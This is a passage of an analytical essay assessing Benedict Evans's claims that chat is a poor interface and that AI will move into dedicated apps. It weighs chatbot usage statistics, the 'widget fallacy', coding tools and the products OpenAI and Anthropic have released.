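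The first reply has some independent support. *24th January 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Jasmine Sun's observation that if you tell a friend they can now create any app, they'll say it sounds cool but never build one, because most people's problems aren't "software-shaped". But this applies only to people writing their own programs. Someone who wants pictures on a menu can ask for them without having to imagine a tool. The second reply might also weaken, because an agent with access to someone's files and email could detect that he copies the same figures every Friday and offer to take over. Evans assigns that job to "forward-deployed engineers", who walk around a law firm looking for things to automate, and he doesn't consider whether the model could do some of the looking.

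The third reply is the strongest, because a more intelligent model doesn't remove the need for 500 people to follow the same procedure. But that reply doesn't defend Karpathy's menu app, which involved no colleagues, records or risk. The app's task looked like a product by the logic of 2023, when Evans expected single-purpose interfaces even if they were "pretty thin", but by the logic of 2026 it belongs in a general tool.

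### Ten graduates or four thousand

Evans illustrates the choice with hiring. PwC, the accounting firm, takes on 3,000 to 4,000 graduates a year and uses dedicated software to manage them. A firm hiring five or ten uses email, a shared folder and Google Sheets, and buys something more specialised when it outgrows them. Even at PwC, a small team may track candidates for one job in Google Sheets because the official system is too inflexible.

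Invented numbers can illustrate what AI changes. Suppose there are 20 applicants per place and each takes 15 minutes of administration. The firm hiring ten people spends 50 hours a year on this, and PwC, hiring 4,000, spends 20,000. Dedicated software that halves the work saves the small firm 25 hours and PwC 10,000. Now suppose AI inside the spreadsheet cuts the 15 minutes to three. Software that halves the remaining work saves the small firm five hours, which is hardly worth a subscription, but it still saves PwC 2,000. PwC also has to show that it treated 80,000 applicants fairly, however few hours the administration takes.

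So the small firm might stay in its spreadsheet for longer, Evans says, and may then come across a new app that solves this problem and another it hadn't thought of. He writes that AI "creates new choices and moves the thresholds," but doesn't say how far the thresholds move. If they move a long way, many products for small businesses lose their market, while PwC goes on buying much as before.

The same essay calls the chatbot "a new freeform space" next to Excel and email, which takes some tasks from them and from specialised apps and loses other tasks to specialised apps. This revises Evans's 2023 view that ChatGPT sometimes looked more like the first PCs, which still needed software, than like Excel. Putting the chatbot beside Excel gives it a permanent place alongside a successful product. Four months before the essay, the slides of *AI eats the world* (2026) had called chat "a terrible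 UX" and proposed, as part of a provisional thesis, that the AI labs can't build or generate all the apps.

### Everything through one window

A chatbot might also serve as the interface to specialised products instead of replacing them. Saxton (2026), in *The Anything App*, expects people to state what they want in one conversation while the AI uses the apps behind it. Companies could then keep their audited systems, so Evans's point about accountability doesn't count against this arrangement. Saxton shares several of Evans's complaints about chat, and adds that it is a poor way to make precise adjustments such as dragging a boundary on a map. Like Mollick, he expects the system to generate a suitable screen when needed.

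OpenAI tried a version of this in October 2025, when it let other companies' apps run inside ChatGPT. Stratechery described a demonstration in which Canva designed a poster for a dog-walking business and Zillow produced an interactive map of homes for sale in Pittsburgh. In *12 October 2025*, Evans asked whether he really wanted to see half the Zillow website, and why these apps should work when widgets had always failed.

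By February 2026 Evans had named the "widget fallacy", the belief that a simple standard interface can stand in for many different complex products. He argues that this fails because users soon hit an exception that needs the product's full interface and a human decision, and because companies don't want to become "someone else's dumb API call" and lose control of the customer. He notes that Instacart makes all its profits from showing ads, which shoppers who order groceries through ChatGPT might never see. But he allows that "maybe it will all work this time".

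His first reason depends on what the window can display, so it should weaken as agents learn to operate full websites and models generate better screens. Evans himself raises the possibility of moving away from fixed screens, in a passage Big Medium quoted in 2026, and says that no one really knows. The browser is also an awkward precedent for him, since it is one general window through which people use thousands of products. But unlike ChatGPT, the browser lets each company control the whole page and manage its own customers.

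The remaining problem is incentives, which better models won't fix. But companies give up control when somebody else has the customers. Hotels resent the commissions that booking sites charge but still list their rooms there. If enough people begin their shopping in a chatbot, retailers may have to accept similar terms.

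## Has the use of chatbots since 2023 borne him out?

Evans has looked at chatbot usage figures about once a year since the 2023 essay. Each time he has found that a great many people use chatbots but few use them much, and he suspects that the product is part of the reason.

### The people who hadn't been back

In July 2024, Evans wrote in *The AI summer* that a quarter to a third of people in the developed world had tried ChatGPT, but that most of them "haven't been back." He qualified this in the next lines, saying that most had played with it once or twice, or returned every couple of weeks. He added that surveys had shown little growth in active users for nine to twelve months, and that Google searches seemed to follow the school holidays.

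His explanation was that ChatGPT looked finished when it wasn't. The web and the iPhone both had a slow early period in which people worked out what they were for, and Apple hadn't planned the App Store. ChatGPT skipped that period and had 100 million users in two months. Evans thought Microsoft had also mistaken the technology for a finished product when it rushed an LLM into its Bing search engine in early 2023. Companies were still at an early stage too. Accenture, the consulting firm, had announced $300 million of generative AI work spread over 300 projects, and at $1 million each Evans took these to be pilots.

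The lull in active users didn't last. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million by October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. In *DevDay 2026 Recap*, OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, though that total covers all its products. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, but a monthly total is much easier to reach than a weekly one.

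Many people came back to chatbots, or new users arrived and stayed. Evans was wrong if he meant that most people had tried chatbots and given up on them. But a billion people could each use chatbots very little, and since 2025 his argument has been about how much each person uses them.

### How often is often enough?

Evans, in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, estimated in May 2025 that between 5% and 15% of people found a use for a chatbot every day. At least twice as many knew how to use one but found it useful only about once a week. (He also gave a figure of 1 billion weekly users worldwide. That was too high, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still saying "more than 800 million" five months later.)

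Other surveys from the period show similar results. Dubach's *Is AI Really Eating the World?* cites Deloitte's June 2025 finding that roughly 20% of American consumers used chatbots daily and another 34% weekly or monthly. The daily share is higher than Evans's, but occasional users still outnumber daily users by 1.7 to 1. In his May 2026 slides, Evans drew the same conclusion from newer surveys of American adults, teenagers and young people, the latest from March 2026. He also found the pattern in workplace use, based on Gallup data running to December 2025.

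Evans mixes two measures when he describes the gap as a bad ratio of daily to weekly active users. A company counts everyone who uses the product on a given day as a daily active user, while a survey counts only people who say they use it every day. Suppose 10% of people use a chatbot every day and another 20% use it three days a week. The survey ratio would be 33%. But on an average day 18.6% of people would use the chatbot, so the company's ratio would be 62%. If the occasional users came only once a week, the company's ratio would be 43%. We can't tell from the survey figures alone which of these is nearer the truth, but both are higher than the survey ratio.

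The standard of daily use comes from social media. Evans writes that if someone opened WhatsApp once a month, it wasn't working for them, and he asks why Altman always quotes weekly users instead of daily ones. That's a fair question, but people open WhatsApp every day partly because other people write to them, and ChatGPT users usually have no one waiting for a reply. Daily use is also an odd test for Evans to apply, because he expects tools for particular tasks to replace the chatbot. A tool for filing taxes or planning a trip may be excellent and go unopened for months.

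Evans would reply that the industry set the standard. If AI is supposed to transform how people use computers, a product they use once a week hasn't done it. That counts against the larger claims made for ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that weekly users would prefer something else.

### A thousand messages a year

Evans put the case more sharply in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), where he called ChatGPT's usage "a mile wide but an inch deep." ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only 5% of them paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025.

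The message figure comes from OpenAI's end-of-year promotion, which told people how much they had used the product. Evans's later slides describe the totals as reported by users and give the highest and lowest seen at each rank, so the figure is an estimate, though probably a decent one.

Evans notes that 1,000 messages a year is 2.7 a day. In the next paragraph he says 80% of users open ChatGPT "a couple of times a week at most", which doesn't follow. Someone who asked two questions every day of 2025 would have sent 730 messages and been in the bottom 80%. At four messages a sitting, 1,000 messages make 250 sittings, or nearly five a week. At ten a sitting, they make about two a week, which is Evans's figure. The annual total limits how many messages people sent, but it is weak evidence of how many days they used ChatGPT. It also understates how often new users used it. A person who joined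 on 1 October and sent ten messages a day would have finished the year with 920.

Some of the evidence supports Evans on volume. That 80% sent at most a thousand messages each, and many must have sent far fewer. A larger study by economists at OpenAI and elsewhere, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), counted about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025. That is an average of 26 messages per user per week, and heavy users pull the average up. Most people's use was light, but the evidence doesn't support "a couple of times a week."

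Evans makes a similar slip with American teenagers. He says they are much more likely to use a chatbot a few times a week or less often than to use one several times a day, but this comparison leaves out those who use one about once a day.

The payment figure is weaker evidence than it looks about whether a text box is the right interface. Five per cent of 800 to 900 million users is 40 to 45 million people paying for a chatbot. Most of the rest have a free version, and people don't pay for web search either, even when they depend on it. The figure does matter a good deal to OpenAI, which has to cover the cost of serving everyone else and has turned to advertising to do it.

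### Bad habits or a bad product?

Evans offers two explanations for light use. It might be a time problem, in which case weekly users will gradually become daily ones as the models improve and people drop old habits. Or it might be a product problem, in which case the technology still needs its equivalent of the iPhone. When Evans was a junior telecoms analyst in 2000, everyone asked him what the killer app for 3G mobile networks would be. It turned out to be having the internet in your pocket, but somebody had to offer it in a different way first.

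The two explanations are hard to separate, as they were with the iPhone. Apple sold only 5.4 million iPhones in the first year, and sales didn't take off until 2010. People were getting used to the device in those years, but Apple was also changing it, most obviously by adding the App Store.

OpenAI calls the problem a "capability gap" between what the models can do and what people do with them. Evans thinks OpenAI uses the phrase to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that it doesn't yet meet a need well enough for many people to keep using it. He has a point that the phrase puts the shortfall on users. But a lack of product-market fit is a strange way to describe a product that grew from 100 million weekly users to more than 800 million in about two years. It would be more accurate to say that ChatGPT meets some needs well and that OpenAI wants it to meet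 more.

Chatterji and colleagues provide the most useful evidence for the time explanation. People who had joined by early 2023 sent fewer messages each for a while, then began sending more in late 2024, and by mid-2025 were sending more than ever. They had the same basic text box throughout and found more to do with it. Habit can't explain all of the increase, because the models improved over the same period and OpenAI added features such as web search. Still, if the text box were the main obstacle, we'd expect these early users' activity to have levelled off.

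OpenAI hopes that advertising will pay for giving free users its most expensive models, and that those users will then use ChatGPT more. Evans doubts that better models will be enough. He argues that a smarter ChatGPT may not help someone who can't think of anything to do with it this week, and that the problem is at least as likely to be the blank screen or the chatbot itself. That was a reasonable guess in February 2026, but the early users are some evidence against it.

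The evidence on how people use ChatGPT is more mixed for Evans. Nearly 80% of the conversations in the OpenAI study were requests for practical guidance, information, or help with writing. Question and answer suits these tasks rather well, and Evans had allowed in 2023 that there would be some like this. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, which is where his case for dedicated software is strongest. But ChatGPT's logs only show the tasks that people bring to it. If someone opened ChatGPT, couldn't see how it would help with a kitchen renovation, and left without typing anything, the study would have no record of the renovation. Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots' abilities don't match what users need, and evidence for that would have to come from people like this.

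Evans suggested in 2025 that most people might end up using this technology as features inside other products. Someone who reads an AI summary above their search results, or lets a phone tidy up a photo, doesn't count as a chatbot user. The number of people using ChatGPT could therefore rise or fall whether or not the prediction came true. Dodds, in *AI beyond the chat interface*, quotes Evans making nearly the same point, that nobody knows yet what the products will be and the right metric depends on that. This is a good reason to be cautious about figures for daily users, including when Evans cites them.

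### Coding

Programmers use AI heavily. One of Evans's May 2026 slides, captioned "ChatGPT, make me a chart of product-market fit," uses Andreessen Horowitz's figures to show what companies were spending on AI in March, by type of use. Coding is the largest of the eight uses, ahead of legal work and customer support, on a scale that runs to $4 billion a year.

By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue from all their products by July 2026. But Lorica (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?*, lists dependence on coding among the risks revealed in Anthropic's IPO prospectus.

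At first sight this is just what Evans predicted. Coding was one of the first things people found ChatGPT useful for, and the serious work then moved to tools built for it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor. Programming made up only about 4% of the messages in the 2025 study of ChatGPT. (The study didn't cover the specialised tools, so it can't show that the work moved there, but the low figure fits.)

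Evans's argument fits less well with who makes these coding tools. In 2023 he defended small companies that put an interface on someone else's model, and by May 2026 he was proposing in his slides that models would become infrastructure while innovation moved to the products built on them. Yet two of the leading coding tools come from companies that make the models. Cursor, the big independent success, was the kind of wrapper Evans had defended, but it was then bought by SpaceX, which has its own models, in a deal listed in Stratechery's *AI & Machine Learning*. OpenAI responded by withdrawing its models from the editor, according to Rangle (2026). The sale shows that a wrapper can be worth buying, but the withdrawal shows the risk its critics worried about, which is that a supplier can cut off the models a wrapper depends on.

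Claude Code started in the terminal, the plain window where programmers type commands, and people direct it by typing what they want. In 2023 Evans treated this kind of interface as a return to something consumer computing left behind decades ago. Programming is the field where AI has gone furthest, and programmers type prompts all day and don't seem to mind.

Programmers are about the only profession that kept the command line by choice. They also have everything around the prompt that Evans said a chatbot lacks. The code sits in files they can open and edit, and their software shows which lines the agent changed, lets them run tests, and can undo the changes. So coding is good evidence for his complaint that a chat window gives people nothing to work on, but evidence against his complaint about typing instructions, at least for people who were already comfortable doing it.

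Coding may also have come first because an agent can test a program, check its own work and try again, which has nothing to do with interfaces. Evans allows for this in the same slides, where he says AI can automate tasks whose results can be verified at scale. If that is the main reason, a single-purpose tool for divorce lawyers won't repeat the success of Claude Code, however well designed it is, because no test suite can check a custody argument.

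### What the model makers have built

OpenAI and Anthropic know far more about how people use chatbots than Evans does, and neither now relies on a single chat box. OpenAI has Sora, a web browser, apps that run inside ChatGPT, and a desktop app that combines chat, Work and Codex. In November 2025 it added a shopping assistant to ChatGPT, shortly after Google introduced its own (Evans, 2025). Anthropic has Claude Code, Cowork, Claude Design and a Claude add-in for Excel, where users can refer to the numbers already in their spreadsheet.

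Both companies have released many single-purpose tools, though each is best known for a general one. This supports the 2023 essay's view of the form products would take, especially for work. But most of these tools still begin with an empty text box, and many are in the same app as the chatbot. Someone who plans a dinner in ChatGPT and then switches to Codex has changed tools but is still using an OpenAI product.

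Evans doesn't give the companies much credit for design. He summed up OpenAI's strategy in 2025 as "everything, all at once, yesterday", and counted two attempts at an app platform. He also quotes Fidji Simo, who ran product at OpenAI, describing how the researchers come up with something and then ask her how she is going to use it in chat. He thinks this is backwards, because a product team should start from what the customer needs, and a team that starts from the research ends up adding buttons. He also complains that Cowork, a tool for office workers, requires them to install Git, a program developers use to track versions of their code. That requirement probably reflects the habits of the programmers who built Cowork.

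The habit Simo describes would also explain why so much ends up in the chat box. OpenAI can add a new ability there quickly, and hundreds of millions of people will see it. So the chat box's survival partly reflects what is convenient for OpenAI, as well as what users like.

### How sure is Evans?

Evans has become more confident and then less so since he wrote "probably" in October 2023. In July 2024 he said more bluntly that an LLM looks like a product but isn't one, though he allowed that LLMs might eventually do the whole job by themselves ("But not this year"). By May 2025 he was less sure, and wrote that the chatbot might be right only for some people and some uses, adding, "I don't think we can know that."

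A year later, one of his slides said "Chat is a terrible UX" (user experience) and that general use needs apps. This is his bluntest statement on the subject, but he put it under the heading "A provisional thesis" and warned that these might be the wrong answers to what he hoped were the right questions. Budd (2026), in *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans' Latest AI Deck*, reads the whole presentation as a set of lenses more than a single argument, which seems right. Evans gave his next presentation, "AI Questions", at the Slush conference in Helsinki in November 2026. In September, between the two, he described the chatbot as one more freeform tool alongside Excel and email, which suggests a milder view than "terrible".

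Some of this is less contradictory than it sounds. Evans could be sure about whether chat is pleasant to use and still have no idea whether it will win, since plenty of software that people complain about has lasted for decades.

The usage figures don't seem to explain why Evans became more confident between May 2025 and May 2026. Chatbots gained hundreds of millions of users, and his best new evidence of light use, the message count, is too weak to support what he concluded from it. The main change in his favour was the growth of coding tools, but their users also work by typing prompts.
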